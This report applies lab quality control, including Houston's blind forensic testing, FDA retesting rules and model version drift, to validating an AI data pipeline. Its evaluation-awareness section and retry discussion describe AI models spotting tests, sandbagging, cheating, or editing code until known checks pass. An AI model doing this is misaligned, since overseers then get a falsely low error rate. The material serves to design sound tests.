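*Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes a 1977 national study in which laboratories received both declared samples and samples that resembled routine submissions. False negatives and false positives were both more frequent on the disguised samples.

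### Declared tests that are too easy

A declared test can also overstate participants' accuracy by being easy. Scurich and Albright (2026), in *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence*, examine the tests taken by firearms examiners, who compare marks on bullets and cartridge cases to decide whether the same gun fired them. Error rates on the tests sold by Collaborative Testing Services, a major supplier, are generally 1% or less. These tests are usually easy for a competent analyst, and the company's president has acknowledged commercial pressure to make them easier.

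If almost everyone answers every question correctly, the results cannot distinguish good examiners from mediocre ones or show how errors increase with difficulty. Examiners cite their scores in court as evidence of expertise, although the company says its tests do not establish an error rate for the field.

A harder test in 2023 gave a very different result. Examiners received sample bullets from one gun and had to decide whether it had fired each of four other bullets. It had fired none of them. One of the four came from an obviously different type of gun, and 275 of 279 examiners excluded it. The 840 answers for the other three bullets included 161 false matches, 272 correct exclusions and 407 "inconclusive" answers. The error rate depends heavily on how the scorer treats the inconclusive answers.

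| Treatment of "inconclusive" | Calculation | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Include it in the total, but not as an error | 161 / 840 | 19% |
| Leave it out | 161 / 433 | 37% |
| Count it as an error | 568 / 840 | 68% |

The examiners' professional association investigated and ruled out swapped samples as the cause. It found that some examiners had relied on information or expectations unrelated to the marks, and that others had misunderstood their laboratory's policy on inconclusive results and guessed. Scurich and Albright think this explanation puts too much weight on individual mistakes and too little on weaknesses in the tests and the discipline.

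The 2023 test was declared, so a hard enough test can expose errors even when participants know about it. Disguising an easy test does not make it informative. If a tester hides a clean table among an AI pipeline's real work, the tester will learn little from a correct AUC about how the pipeline handles missing blood samples.

### How Houston makes a disguised case

The Houston Forensic Science Center tests evidence mainly for the city's police. In September 2015 it began sending its own analysts test cases disguised as routine work. It started with blood alcohol and later added drugs, firearms, fingerprints, DNA, and phones and video. Its Quality Division, which is separate from the laboratory sections, runs the program.

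For each case, quality staff invent a suspect with a name, date of birth and Houston address, and obtain a case number from the police records system. To imitate a drink-driving case, they buy blood with a known alcohol concentration and remove the supplier's labels. They then put the tubes in the kit that police officers use, fill in the form and seal the kit. Other items go through the police property room, where they receive the usual barcode.

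An analyst can see who requested a test, so the request has to appear to come from a police officer. Several officers have allowed the Quality Division to submit requests in their names. Quality staff then tell the officer about the case, because an officer who did not recognise it could reveal that it was a test if an analyst called with a question.

Analysts know that the program exists but not which cases belong to it. Some managers know more, since firearms managers create the bullets and cartridge cases for their section, and fingerprint managers assign most comparison cases so that no examiner keeps seeing the same invented person.

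Invented evidence could cause harm if it entered a database that police use to find suspects. Houston prevents this differently for each kind of evidence:

- For fingerprints, the Center has entered five sets of prints in the local database under false names. Its employees' real prints are in the state and national databases, so a search there could identify the employee who left the print. Quality staff therefore invent only property and nonviolent crimes, for which examiners search only the local database.
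- For DNA, analysts must compare unknown profiles with an internal list that includes staff and purchased samples. This keeps planted profiles out of the national database, but it also means that the test covers only the analysis and interpretation of the DNA.
- For firearms, police normally enter cartridge cases in a national ballistics database before sending them to the laboratory. Quality staff skip this step and package the evidence as though it had taken place, according to Neuman, Hundl and colleagues (2022), in *Blind testing in firearms*.

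### How often analysts recognised the tests

From September 2015 to the end of 2018, the Center submitted 973 cases. Analysts completed 901 of them in that period and recognised 51 as tests. The 901 include 40 "blind verifications", in which a second firearms examiner works without seeing the first examiner's conclusion but knows about the exercise. Of the other 861 cases, analysts recognised 51, or 5.9%. The table shows the figures from Hundl and colleagues by type of work.

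| Work | Completed | Recognised | Share recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alcohol and drugs in blood and urine | 381 | 13 | 3.4% |
| Seized drugs | 284 | 31 | 10.9% |
| Comparing fingerprints | 107 | 1 | 0.9% |
| Developing fingerprints on objects | 34 | 3 | 8.8% |
| Firearms | 25 | 3 | 12.0% |
| DNA and body fluids | 16 | 0 | 0% |
| Phones, audio and video | 14 | 0 | 0% |

The smallest groups provide little evidence about how often analysts recognise test samples. Even if analysts could recognise 17% of DNA test cases, they would have a 5% chance of recognising none of 16.

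Small details revealed many of the tests. Handwriting on some blood kits was too neat for a police officer, so quality staff began writing with their other hand. Several kits with consecutive case numbers once arrived together and ended up in the same batch. Two drug analysts who worked near each other noticed that their samples had almost identical spectra. One firearms examiner recognised a gun from the laboratory's own collection. A fingerprint examiner saw from the custody record that the Quality Division had handled the item.

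Realistic material helped disguise the test samples. The Center first bought pure drug standards, which did not look like drugs sold on the street. It later obtained real drugs, phones and guns that the police were about to destroy.

To encourage analysts to report tests they recognize, the Center gives them a coffee-shop gift card for identifying a test and explaining how they did so. A wrong guess costs them one dollar. Analysts may still leave some recognized tests unreported, so the true recognition rate may be higher. The rate should also be compared with how often analysts wrongly suspect real cases, because if they suspect 6% of tests and 6% of real cases, they cannot tell the two apart.

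### Results on the disguised cases

Analysts completed all 901 cases satisfactorily by the Center's own standards, some of which are lenient for good reason. An analyst who finds no fingerprints on an object still passes if they used the right techniques in the right order, because touching an object does not always leave a usable print. The few unexpected results came from faulty preparation of the test samples. In one case, quality staff had contaminated a cocaine sample with methamphetamine, and the analyst correctly reported both.

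The disguised cases also exposed weaknesses in procedures. On one drug submission, a supervisor and an analyst both overlooked a ticked box for a fingerprint examination and went ahead with the drug analysis. The Center then added a third check. A test of drug identification alone would not have revealed this mistake.

Results from many disguised cases can also reveal a small bias. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in Blood Alcohol Analysis* (Moral, Hundel and colleagues, 2019) reports on 317 cases. Analysts found no alcohol in any of the 89 negative samples. For samples with a target of 0.08 g/100 mL, results ranged from 0.073 to 0.078 and averaged 0.075, about 6% too low. The average passed because it was within the laboratory's stated uncertainty of about 9%. But every result was below the target, which is also the legal limit for drivers in Texas. The laboratory would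 want to know about this bias even though it favours the driver.

The firearms results are harder to interpret. Neuman and colleagues describe 51 cases reported between December 2015 and June 2021. Quality staff or managers usually marked the bullets and cartridge cases with invisible ultraviolet ink to record which gun had fired each one. The results exclude 12 comparisons in which the mark was missing or had rubbed off and nobody could establish the right answer. This left 529 comparisons with a known answer of "same gun" or "different guns", plus 29 items that were unsuitable for comparison. The examiners correctly identified all 29 as unsuitable.

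| True answer | Comparisons | Correct | Inconclusive | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same gun | 386 | 267 (69%) | 119 (31%) | 0 |
| Different guns | 143 | 37 (26%) | 106 (74%) | 0 |

Examiners never gave a wrong definite answer, but they reached no conclusion on three quarters of the pairs from different guns. The Center does not count an inconclusive answer as an error, because some bullets carry too little information for any examiner to decide. It also deliberately chose difficult material, so the share of inconclusive results may be lower in real cases. Still, the examination would often not have helped an innocent suspect whose gun did not fire the bullet.

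The absence of wrong matches is weaker evidence than it seems. The 143 comparisons would rule out an error rate above about 2% if they were independent, but they come from at most 51 cases, and the same bullet can appear in several comparisons. Two examiners also had to agree on each conclusion, and the second could normally see what the first had decided. Scurich and Albright argue that this kind of check tends to reinforce mistakes. Some examiners may also have recognised the tests, since Hundl and colleagues counted three recognised firearms cases by the end of 2018.

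US courts may consider a method's known error rate when deciding whether to admit expert evidence. The law review article *Solving Daubert's Dilemma for the Forensic Sciences Through Blind Testing* argues that Houston's program puts it on track to supply the missing error rates. This seems plausible for blood alcohol, where the Center has hundreds of results, but less so for firearms.

Reports on an AI pipeline that may answer "undecided" should likewise give the share of undecided answers next to the error rate, because a pipeline could avoid all errors by answering "undecided" for every difficult table.

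The program has continued to grow, and by September 2025 the Center had submitted 4,078 cases, according to Houston Forensic Science Center's *Board of Directors Public Meeting Minutes* (2025). That year the cases also helped confirm a manufacturing defect in products from Qiagen, which supplies DNA laboratories. Houston Forensic Science Center's *Board of Directors Public Meeting Minutes* (2026) report 362 submissions for 2025 but not how many of them analysts recognised as tests, so it is hard to know how well the tests are still disguised.

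The pace is slower than the Center once planned. In 2018, its goals for all sections totaled 71 cases a month, about 5% of completed work. By spring 2026, the combined goal was 28, mainly because the goal for seized drugs had fallen from 30 to seven. The Center submitted 29 cases in March and 28 in April, including a few blind verifications, according to Houston Forensic Science Center's *Board of Directors Meeting* (2026).

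### Evaluation awareness in AI models

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, in 12 AI models. The researchers collected 746 records of AI models at work, mostly chats and coding sessions, with 413 from tests and 333 from real use. Each of the 12 models read the records and answered up to five questions about each one, such as whether the conversation was an evaluation. A record's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test.

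The researchers summarised the scores with the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen test record scores higher than a randomly chosen real one, with ties counting as half. Suppose two test records score 1.0 and 0.6, and two real records score 0.8 and 0.2. The test record scores higher in three of the four possible pairings of a test record with a real one, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 on average, and perfect discrimination gives 1.

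The 12 models' scores ranged from 0.76 (Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5) to 0.89 (Claude Opus 4.6). For Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest model in the study scored highest among that company's models. Stronger models released since then may be even better at spotting tests.

These figures measure what a model can detect when asked. Li and colleagues selected the questions that worked best for each model and treat the results as an upper limit on what it would notice unprompted. This assumes that the models answered honestly, which nobody has verified. The results also depend on the records being judged. A model's writing style affected how test-like a real conversation seemed, and every judging model rated conversations written by Claude models as more like real use. Tables of drug concentrations might be easier or harder to classify than chats and coding sessions.

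Searching a pipeline's logs for remarks such as "this seems to be a test" is a poor substitute for asking the model. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) used the internal activity of six models to separate test prompts from real ones, with an AUROC above 0.7 at each model's best layer. But when they gave the models 1,000 prompts from an honesty test, at least 94% of each model's responses contained no sign that it had noticed the test, and the internal signal barely predicted which responses did. The signal may partly reflect subject or style, since test prompts and real chats differ in many ways, but a log without such remarks is still weak evidence that a test went unnoticed.

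### Whether recognition changes the work

A model that recognises a test might still work as usual. Much of the evidence Li and colleagues cite for changed behaviour concerns safety. In several studies, when researchers altered the internal activity linked to test awareness, the models' safety-related behaviour also changed. Li and colleagues also warn that a model might deliberately do badly on tests of ability or use its knowledge of the test to cheat.

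In data-analysis pilot runs by Bertran and colleagues, some agents recognised a famous dataset and recalled published findings about it. This changed how they worked, although recognising a dataset is different from recognising a test. To find out whether a particular pipeline calculates an AUC more carefully when the work looks like a test, a tester would need an experiment like the blood lead study, sending the same tables once as an open test and once as routine work.

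The possible effect on a test score is easy to calculate. Let t be the share of planted tests that the pipeline suspects, and r the share of real jobs that it wrongly suspects. Let a be its error rate when it suspects a test, and b its error rate otherwise. If the planted and real jobs are equally difficult, then

error rate on tests = t × a + (1 − t) × b

error rate on real jobs = r × a + (1 − r) × b

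Subtracting the first from the second gives

underestimate = (t − r) × (b − a)

Suppose the pipeline classifies 80% of tests and 20% of real jobs as tests, which corresponds to an AUROC of 0.80. If it makes errors on 2% of the jobs it classifies as tests and 10% of the others, its error rate is 3.6% on tests and 8.4% on real jobs. The tester would measure less than half of the error rate on real jobs.

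The score is accurate whenever the pipeline suspects real jobs as often as tests, because t − r is then zero, so the tester does not have to eliminate suspicion. At Houston's recognition rate of 5.9%, the underestimate would be at most 5.9% of the difference between b and a, which is usually negligible, but an AI model that can recognise most tests is a much larger problem.

### Planting tables in the example pipeline

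Suppose a company sends the example pipeline 400 requests a month, each with one patient's table. If 5% are tests, as Houston aimed for in 2018, the company plants 20 tables a month. In three months it has 60 results, one more than the 59 error-free results needed to rule out an error rate of 5% or more.

A small team, separate from the people who run and improve the pipeline, should prepare the tests. It should keep a list of planted tables and their answers where the pipeline cannot read it. Other staff should know that tests take place but not which requests are tests.

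The team first studies a few hundred recent requests, recording how people name their files, which columns and units they use, how they word their instructions, and who sends the requests and at what time of day. It also gives the planted tables about the same mix of flaws as the real ones, as in a file-based round.

Some planted tables can come from a simulator. Others can start as real tables from old studies, much as Houston uses drugs and guns that the police no longer need. The team changes the patient's identifiers and adds a known curve to the concentrations, as in the standard addition test described earlier. Two experts have calculated the old table's AUC, and the correct answer is that value plus the AUC of the added curve. The table keeps its odd formatting and gaps. The pipeline must not have access to the original, because it could detect that the two tables are nearly identical.

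An AI agent might recognise a test from file details that a person would rarely check. A spreadsheet may record its author, its creation time and the program that made it. If the same employee created every planted file at midnight, the agent can identify the tests without looking at the concentrations, as the Houston examiner did from the custody record. The team should compare the planted files' details with those of real files and correct any that stand out.

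Next, the team gets permission to use the account of a colleague who normally sends requests, and tells the colleague which ones are planted, in case the pipeline replies with a question. The team spreads the planted requests over normal working days and sends them through the usual channel. It should not use a special server or a longer time limit than usual.

### Measuring recognition

After the pipeline returns its results, the team can measure how recognisable the tests were. In a separate copy of the pipeline, the team gives the same AI model a mixture of planted and real requests and asks which are tests. The team has to wait and use a separate copy because the question could lead the working pipeline to treat requests as possible tests.

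The team then calculates the AUROC. If the model is only guessing among m planted and n real requests, the standard error is about

√((m + n + 1) / (12 × m × n))

With 59 planted and 59 real requests, the standard error is 0.053, so guessing will usually give an AUROC between 0.40 and 0.60. A result of 0.75 would be clear evidence that the planted requests look different. The team can ask the model for its reasons, as Houston asks its analysts, but should check them by changing one detail at a time. A Houston firearms examiner once correctly identified a test because the gun "smelled familiar", although she had never examined that gun.

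If the pipeline can still recognise the tests, the team can check whether this affects its accuracy by giving it each table twice, once as ordinary work and once with a note that it is a test. The two runs take place in separate sessions with no shared memory. Half of the tables should carry the note the first time, in case the pipeline changes during the experiment. If the error rates are similar, recognition probably has little effect on accuracy.

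Small differences need many tables. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the one in the blood lead study, 17.7% against 4.5%, the team needs about 90 tables of each kind. For a difference of 5% against 2%, it needs about 600. (These figures treat the two sets of results as independent. Using the same tables for both may reduce the number.)

If the pipeline recognises nearly all the disguised tests, its error rate may be similar in both conditions but higher on real work. The comparison is therefore convincing only when the AUROC for the disguised tables is reasonably close to 0.5. Otherwise, experts should also check a random sample of the pipeline's real results.

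### Keeping invented patients out of the results

A planted table must never become part of a real study. If three invented patients, each with an AUC of 40 mg·h/L, were mistakenly included in a study of 60 real patients who average 20 mg·h/L, the average would rise to about 21, an error of 5% that no reader of the report would notice.

The safest method is to plant whole requests from an invented study, so that their results don't belong to any real study. The company also needs a conventional program between the pipeline and its databases to check each result against the team's list, divert the planted ones and count them. If the team planted 20 tables and the program diverted 19, nobody should use that month's results until the team has found the missing one.

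The team should test this barrier with a few harmless records before planting anything. It also has to consider what else the pipeline can do, because blocking entry to the database is not enough if an agent can email a doctor or request a trial participant's next dose. In that case, the team should plant only requests that can't have such consequences, as Houston limits its fingerprint tests to property and nonviolent crimes.

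Some pipelines save notes from earlier jobs and consult them later. The team should delete the notes from planted jobs, or the pipeline may use notes about an invented patient when it analyses a real one. Deleting them also makes it harder for the pipeline to learn what the tests look like.

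## Retesting after a failure or a change

A laboratory that fails a check must decide what to do with the results it produced around the same time and when to trust the method again. It faces a similar decision after changing a method that used to work. Both situations are common with AI pipelines, because anyone can rerun a pipeline in minutes and a supplier can change the underlying model without telling users.

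### Results before and after a failed control

Under CLIA, a laboratory may not report patients' results until its control materials have met its criteria. According to eCFR's *Analytic Systems*, if a control fails, the laboratory must review every patient result from the failed run and every result since the last acceptable run, correct the fault, and document what it did. Similarly, if a study fails incurred sample reanalysis and the laboratory cannot find the cause, ICH requires the report to discuss what the failure could mean for the study's validity.

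The number of results to review depends on how often the laboratory runs controls. Suppose the example pipeline analyses 20 tables each working day. If the company checks it with known tables every Monday and one Monday's check fails, 100 earlier results need review. With daily checks, only 20 would need review.

After a failed check, reviewing results back to the last passed check is enough if the fault began at one moment and persisted. But an AI pipeline that makes unrelated mistakes in 5% of tables will pass most of its checks by luck, so an earlier pass doesn't show that the results before it were right. In that case the review should go back at least to the last change in the model, prompt or code.

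### The usual causes of failure

In several studies, researchers have asked laboratories why they failed proficiency tests. *Reasons for Proficiency Testing Failures in Clinical-Chemistry and Blood-Gas Analysis* (Steindel et al., 1996) covered 665 laboratories in a College of American Pathologists program, where 9,268 of 670,489 results (1.4%) were unacceptable. *Good Clinical Laboratory Practices Improved Proficiency Testing Performance at Clinical Trials Centers* (Ibrahim, Dosoo and colleagues, 2012) compared four research centres in Ghana and Burkina Faso with figures the College had published in 2007.

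| Cause | College, 1992 program | College, 2007 figures | Four African centres, 2009–2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method (poor calibration, bad reagents, unclear procedures) | 33.5% | 12% | 73% |
| Technique (wrong dilution, misread slide) | 17.4% | 24% | 4% |
| Clerical (wrong unit, misplaced decimal point) | 11.1% | 51% | 12% |
| Test material or the survey itself | 7.8% | 7% | 7% |
| Unexplained or random | 25.7% | 6% | 4% |
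| Other | 7.4% | – | – |

(The published shares in the first column add up to slightly more than 100%.)

The differences are too large to call any one cause typical. Ibrahim and colleagues suspect that their centres had more trouble with methods because staff had less experience of quality control. The laboratories also explained their own failures, and may have over-reported clerical errors because these are less embarrassing to admit than a bad method.

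The cases closest to an AI-run analysis are those in which participants only interpret data they are given. *Causes behind error rates for predictive biomarker testing* (Keppens, Schuuring and Dequeker, 2020) reports explanations for 514 of 1,167 wrong or failed results in European tests of tumour markers. In 70 of these 514 cases, the laboratory had only interpreted ready-made digital images, and interpretation errors accounted for about 50 of the 70.

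The remedies varied in strength. *The causes of unsatisfactory performance in proficiency testing*, a 2023 survey of 361 participants by Whetton, Firth and colleagues, reports that laboratories responded to human error with staff training in 200 of 252 cases. The African centres changed the procedure as well. One person copied the results onto the answer sheet, a second entered them online, and a third compared the entries with the instrument's printout. Clerical errors fell from 31 in 24 rounds to 10 in 32 rounds. The share of rounds the centres passed rose from 58% to 88%, but they also bought equipment and hired an engineer, so the rise can't be attributed to any single measure.

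Investigating the cause of a failure seems to matter too. *Implementation of GeneXpert MTB/Rif proficiency testing program* reports that a Ugandan reference laboratory visited 23 tuberculosis laboratories after failures, and 17 of them passed their next round. Three laboratories that received no visit and never analysed the cause failed again. Three are too few to prove much, and laboratories that skip an investigation may be worse in other ways.

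### The Barr judgment

The clearest rules against simply repeating a failed test come from medicines manufacturing. When a batch of tablets gives a result outside its specification, either the tablets are bad or the laboratory made a mistake, and the manufacturer has a financial reason to prefer the second explanation.

In *U.S. v. Barr Laboratories, Inc.* (1993), the US government argued before a federal court in New Jersey that every test result outside specification meant a failed batch. Barr, a maker of generic drugs, argued that a batch failed only if further tests confirmed the result. The court rejected the government's definition, but it also ruled that a company cannot respond with retesting alone. Before any retest, the analyst and a supervisor must check the notebook, the calculations and the instrument, and record what they find.

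The court also required retesting to end at a point fixed beforehand. It did not set a number of retests, because that depends on the test and the product's history. Drawing on an FDA inspector's testimony, it noted that three passes in four tests, or five in six, cannot overcome a failing result, but seven in eight possibly can.

### The FDA's rules on retesting

FDA's *Investigating Out-of-Specification (OOS) Test Results for Pharmaceutical Production* (2022) gives similar guidance. It condemns "testing into compliance", which means repeating a test until it passes and then ignoring the failures. A company should write down the maximum number of retests in advance and not change it based on the results. It is often important for a second analyst, at least as experienced as the first, to do some of the retests.

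If the investigation finds a clear laboratory error, such as a spilled solution, the retest replaces the original result, and the company keeps both on record. If it finds no error, the company has no scientific basis for discarding the failing result and must report and consider every result.

Averaging a failed result with its retests can hide a problem. Suppose a tablet must contain 90% to 110% of its labelled dose, and the first test gives 89% and two retests give 90% and 91%. The average passes, but the retests tend to confirm that the dose is low. Results of 80%, 85% and 105% have the same average, but their spread suggests that the measurement may be unreliable.

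A company can still release a batch after an unexplained failure. In the FDA's example, the first result is 89.5% and seven retests all fall between 98.8% and 99.1%. The laboratory finds no error, and production records and all other tests look normal. The company might then reasonably conclude that the first result did not reflect the batch's quality.

This reasoning does not excuse an AI agent that gets a known table wrong once and then right seven times. The FDA wants to know whether the tablets are good, and the retests measure them again. Because the correct AUC for a known table is already established, the agent's runs instead test how often it makes mistakes. It made one mistake in eight runs, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.3% to 53% for its error rate.

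### The arithmetic of retrying

If a control passes with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one pass in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A method that gets half its QC samples wrong passes the smallest M10 run about 30% of the time, as calculated earlier. With three attempts, its chance of passing at least once is 1 − 0.7³, or 66%. The table compares the effect of four rules on a poor pipeline, which passes 30% of attempts, and a good one, which passes 95%.

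| Rule | Poor pipeline accepted | Good pipeline accepted |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 30% | 95% |
| Up to three attempts, stopping at the first pass | 66% | Over 99.9% |
| Up to ten attempts, stopping at the first pass | 97% | Over 99.9% |
| One attempt; after a failure, seven retests that must all pass | 30% | 98% |

The last rule lets a good pipeline recover from a failed check but hardly helps a poor one pass. It does not replace looking for the cause of the failure, and the 30% in the first row shows that the original check was too small.

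An agent can also retry without being asked. If it can see whether the known tables passed, it may change its code until they do, and a pass will then be weak evidence that the patients' results are correct. The program that checks the tables should therefore hide the outcome from the agent, count the attempts, and use new known tables each time.

Repeating only the real samples whose results look surprising causes a different problem, because it biases the study by leaving plausible-looking errors uncorrected. In bioequivalence studies, ICH does not accept an unexpected concentration as a reason to reanalyze a sample. Rerunning the pipeline only for patients with an odd AUC causes the same bias.

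### Finding the cause in an AI pipeline

The FDA advises laboratories to keep the prepared solutions until someone has checked the results. An analyst can then inject the same solution again, which helps to separate a passing instrument fault from a problem with the sample. For a pipeline, the equivalent is to save the input files, the prompt, the code the agent wrote, its log and the model version. After a failure, an investigator can work through them in order:

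1. Compare the reported AUC with the figure in the log. A difference points to a reporting error.
2. Recalculate the known answer with a separate program, in case the test itself is wrong.
3. Run the saved code again on the same file. If the wrong AUC returns, the fault is in the code or the file. If the AUC is now correct, something such as an interrupted download may have been responsible.
4. Run the whole pipeline on the same table 20 times in new sessions to see how often the mistake recurs. These runs are for diagnosis and cannot turn the failure into a pass.
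5. List everything that changed since the last job that passed.

The right response to a failure may be to change nothing. Ibrahim and colleagues left their systems alone after errors they judged random, because adjusting a working system can cause later failures. Adding a sentence to an AI pipeline's prompt after every odd result is a similar needless adjustment. Each new sentence might also affect tables the pipeline used to get right, so each addition calls for some retesting.

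### Partial, full and cross-validation

ICH M10 matches the amount of retesting to the size of the change. A laboratory needs a full validation when it sets up a method for a drug for the first time, adopts one from the scientific literature, or repurposes a commercial kit for drug development.

A modified method needs only a partial validation, which can range from a single check of accuracy and precision to almost a full validation. Changes that require one include taking smaller blood samples because the patients are children, extending the calibration range, changing the storage conditions, moving the method to another laboratory, and replacing heparin with EDTA as the additive that stops blood from clotting. Changing only the salt form of the same additive does not require a partial validation.

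Cross-validation compares two methods or laboratories whose results will be used together. Both measure the same QC samples, at least three times at each of three concentrations, and at least 30 study samples if available. Cross-validation should be done before the study's analysis begins, if possible. ICH suggests several ways to assess bias but doesn't set a limit on how large it can be.

A Bland-Altman plot shows the difference between two laboratories' results for each sample against the average of the two. Suppose laboratory B reads 4% higher than laboratory A on average over 30 samples, and the differences have a standard deviation of 6%. The 95% confidence interval for the bias is 4% ± 2.045 × 6%/√30, or 1.8% to 6.2%, so the bias is unlikely to be due to chance. If A measured samples from everyone who took the old tablet and B measured samples from everyone who took the new one, the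 new tablet would appear to deliver 4% more drug than it does. ICH strongly discourages using more than one method for the same drug in a single bioequivalence study.

Under CLIA, a laboratory that introduces an FDA-cleared test unchanged must verify that it can match the manufacturer's figures for accuracy, precision and range, and that the manufacturer's normal values suit its patients. If the laboratory modifies the test, it must establish the test's performance for itself, including sensitivity and interference from other substances. By analogy, a hospital that edits the prompt of a purchased AI pipeline can no longer rely on the supplier's validation.

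### Changes to a pipeline and the retesting they call for

ICH M10 lists a new detector or platform among the changes that need partial validation. A new AI model should get more than a minimal check because it may read files, choose calculations and write code differently. The next table applies M10's approach to the example pipeline. As before, the purpose of checking 59 tables is to rule out a 5% error rate.

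| Change | Example | Retesting |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | The supplier replaces the model | Almost full validation: 59 new tables across the intended range, plus the robustness tests; cross-validation if both versions feed one study |
| New prompt | An added instruction to check units | Partial validation: a fixed set of old tables, then new tables with and without unit problems; 59 or more if the instruction affects every calculation |
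| New tool library | An update to the code that calculates areas | Run saved scripts on stored tables and explain every difference, then repeat some complete runs |
| New source of the same data | A second hospital with its own file format | Partial validation on tables in that format |
| New kind of data | Tablets instead of injections | Full validation with new acceptance criteria |
| Second pipeline in one study | Two sites use different models | Cross-validation on known tables and at least 30 real ones |

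*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes running a fixed set of tests automatically whenever the model, the prompt or the document collection changes. The tests check for new errors and do not require identical wording. A fixed set is good for detecting change because both versions process the same tables. It becomes a poor measure of the error rate once developers have used it to correct the pipeline, so the table also specifies new test cases.

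The tester should compare the two versions table by table. Even if each gets 95 of 100 tables right, the new version may have fixed five old mistakes and introduced five others.

### Model updates by the supplier

Many pipelines call a model that runs on the supplier's computers. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) lists what the supplier can change there: the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its output), how it divides text into units, its default instructions, and the software that runs it.

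Even announced updates have unpredictable effects. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) examined five version updates to models that grade essays. The researchers expected the updates to make grading stricter or more lenient without changing how well it agreed with human grades. None of the five updates passed the test for unchanged agreement. Agreement rose slightly between Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, then fell by more than twice as much between 4.5 and 4.6. *Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs* (Venugopal, Mahjoubi and Olivetti, 2026) studied work closer to data analysis. It followed four GPT models on materials science tasks for 18 months and found that performance varied by 9% to 43%.

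Unannounced changes are harder to prove. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a study that tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same model name. The balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations reversed between the two tests. The supplier can assign the same name to a new version, so users who want stability normally choose a name that includes a date.

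A dated model name may not guarantee that the model stays the same. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) used a version of GPT-4o dated August 2024 to study how an AI grader influences the preferences of AI agents. The measured influence averaged 1.18 over eight runs in May 2026 and was exactly zero in all eight runs in June. The researchers checked that the procedure and model name were the same and inferred that the model had been updated without notice. This is a single case, and the exact zeros could also come from a fault they overlooked.

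*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports that one component of a model's bias halved while the model's name stayed the same. A related component did not change, and a single overall score might not have shown this difference.

Some apparent updates are probably ordinary variation, because an unchanged model can give different answers to the same question. In *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), a database function written with Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed a security test the next, which the researchers took as a sign of a silent change. But *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites rates of 2.8% and 7.0% at which the same version gave a different answer when asked again, so some answers would differ between two days without any update. A user should therefore run one version twice to measure this baseline before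 concluding that the supplier changed the model.

### What a user can and cannot keep fixed

Users can store their own prompts, code, software libraries, settings and test tables and keep them unchanged for years, but they cannot control the supplier's default instructions or the software that runs a hosted model. They can normally use an old version of the model only until the supplier withdraws it.

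OpenAI promises in *Deprecations* to give at least six months' notice before withdrawing generally available models and three months' notice for specialised variants, unless safety or compliance requires a faster withdrawal. Preview models may disappear after about two weeks. The first version of GPT-5, dated August 2025, is due to shut down on 11 December 2026, after 16 months, and many clinical trials last longer than that. OpenAI also plans to close its model-testing platform on 30 November 2026, so users should keep their test tables and results elsewhere.

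A model's withdrawal can also go unnoticed. The data company Databricks automatically redirects requests for some retired models to a replacement with the same price and a compatible interface. Databricks lists Gemini 3.6 Flash as one of these models from 19 November 2026, with Gemini 3.8 Flash as its replacement. A pipeline that logs only the model it requested would then record the wrong version.

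*How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) suggests that suppliers let users specify an exact version, keep old versions available for a reasonable time, and assure users that they are doing so. Users with enough computing power can instead download and run an open-weight model, but they also need to keep the software that runs it, because the weights are only part of the system. For a fixed calculation, a reviewed script avoids the problem of changing model versions.

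Including tables with known answers in every job is the best way to detect changes that users cannot prevent. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, a fixed set of test questions showed within hours that the supplier had restricted access to a model.

The notice period is the safest time for cross-validation because a company cannot count on having access to the old model after its shutdown date, although OpenAI may let some developers arrange dedicated capacity to keep using it. Before that date, the company can have both versions analyse the same known tables and at least 30 real ones. It should also save the old version's answers to a larger set, with several runs per table, to compare with those of later models.

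If a model becomes unavailable halfway through a study, the company can validate the new version, reanalyse all the patients' tables with it, and report the old results alongside the new ones. Most laboratories lack this option because each measurement uses up some of the blood sample, whereas a table can be analysed any number of times. The company should decide whether to reanalyse the tables before seeing how the new version changes the study's conclusion. Any AUC already used to set a patient's dose needs a separate review.

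## What routine testing costs

Most of the money spent on these checks usually pays for people's time. An AI pipeline may analyse a test table for a dollar or less, but someone still has to make the table and confirm its correct answer, which can cost far more.

### What the 2022 CLIA rule added

When the US government added 29 substances to compulsory proficiency testing (PT), CMS and CDC (2022) estimated the extra cost at $26 million to $94 million in 2020 dollars. The average laboratory would pay between $695 and $2,511. These figures exclude the cost of PT that laboratories already had to do.

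The agencies priced each sample by adding Medicare's average payment for the test to the PT programs' 2020 catalogue price. They assumed that testing a PT sample costs a laboratory as much as testing a patient's. The range is wide mainly because nobody knew how many laboratories offered the newly listed tests. For laboratories that the College of American Pathologists had not accredited and that did not yet buy PT for these tests, the estimate ran from $7 million to $59 million. The agencies acknowledge that the upper figure may be much too high, because to reach it they assumed that these laboratories offer as many tests as accredited ones, which are often in hospitals.

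A large part of the total is staff time spent adapting to the new rule rather than testing samples. The agencies expected each laboratory to spend four to eight hours reading the rule and updating its procedures, at $93.82 an hour including overhead. That is $375 to $751 per laboratory and $13.5 million to $27 million overall, or about half of the low estimate.

Cost also limited what the scheme can detect. Two rounds of testing a year would be cheaper than three, but the agencies calculated that it would take at least 12 months to identify an unsuccessful laboratory, compared with eight now. They also rejected a requirement for programs to check every new batch of samples for commutability on several types of analyser, because they considered it too expensive and unworkable. Partly as a result, programs grade laboratories against their peer groups, which can hide a bias that the whole group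 shares.

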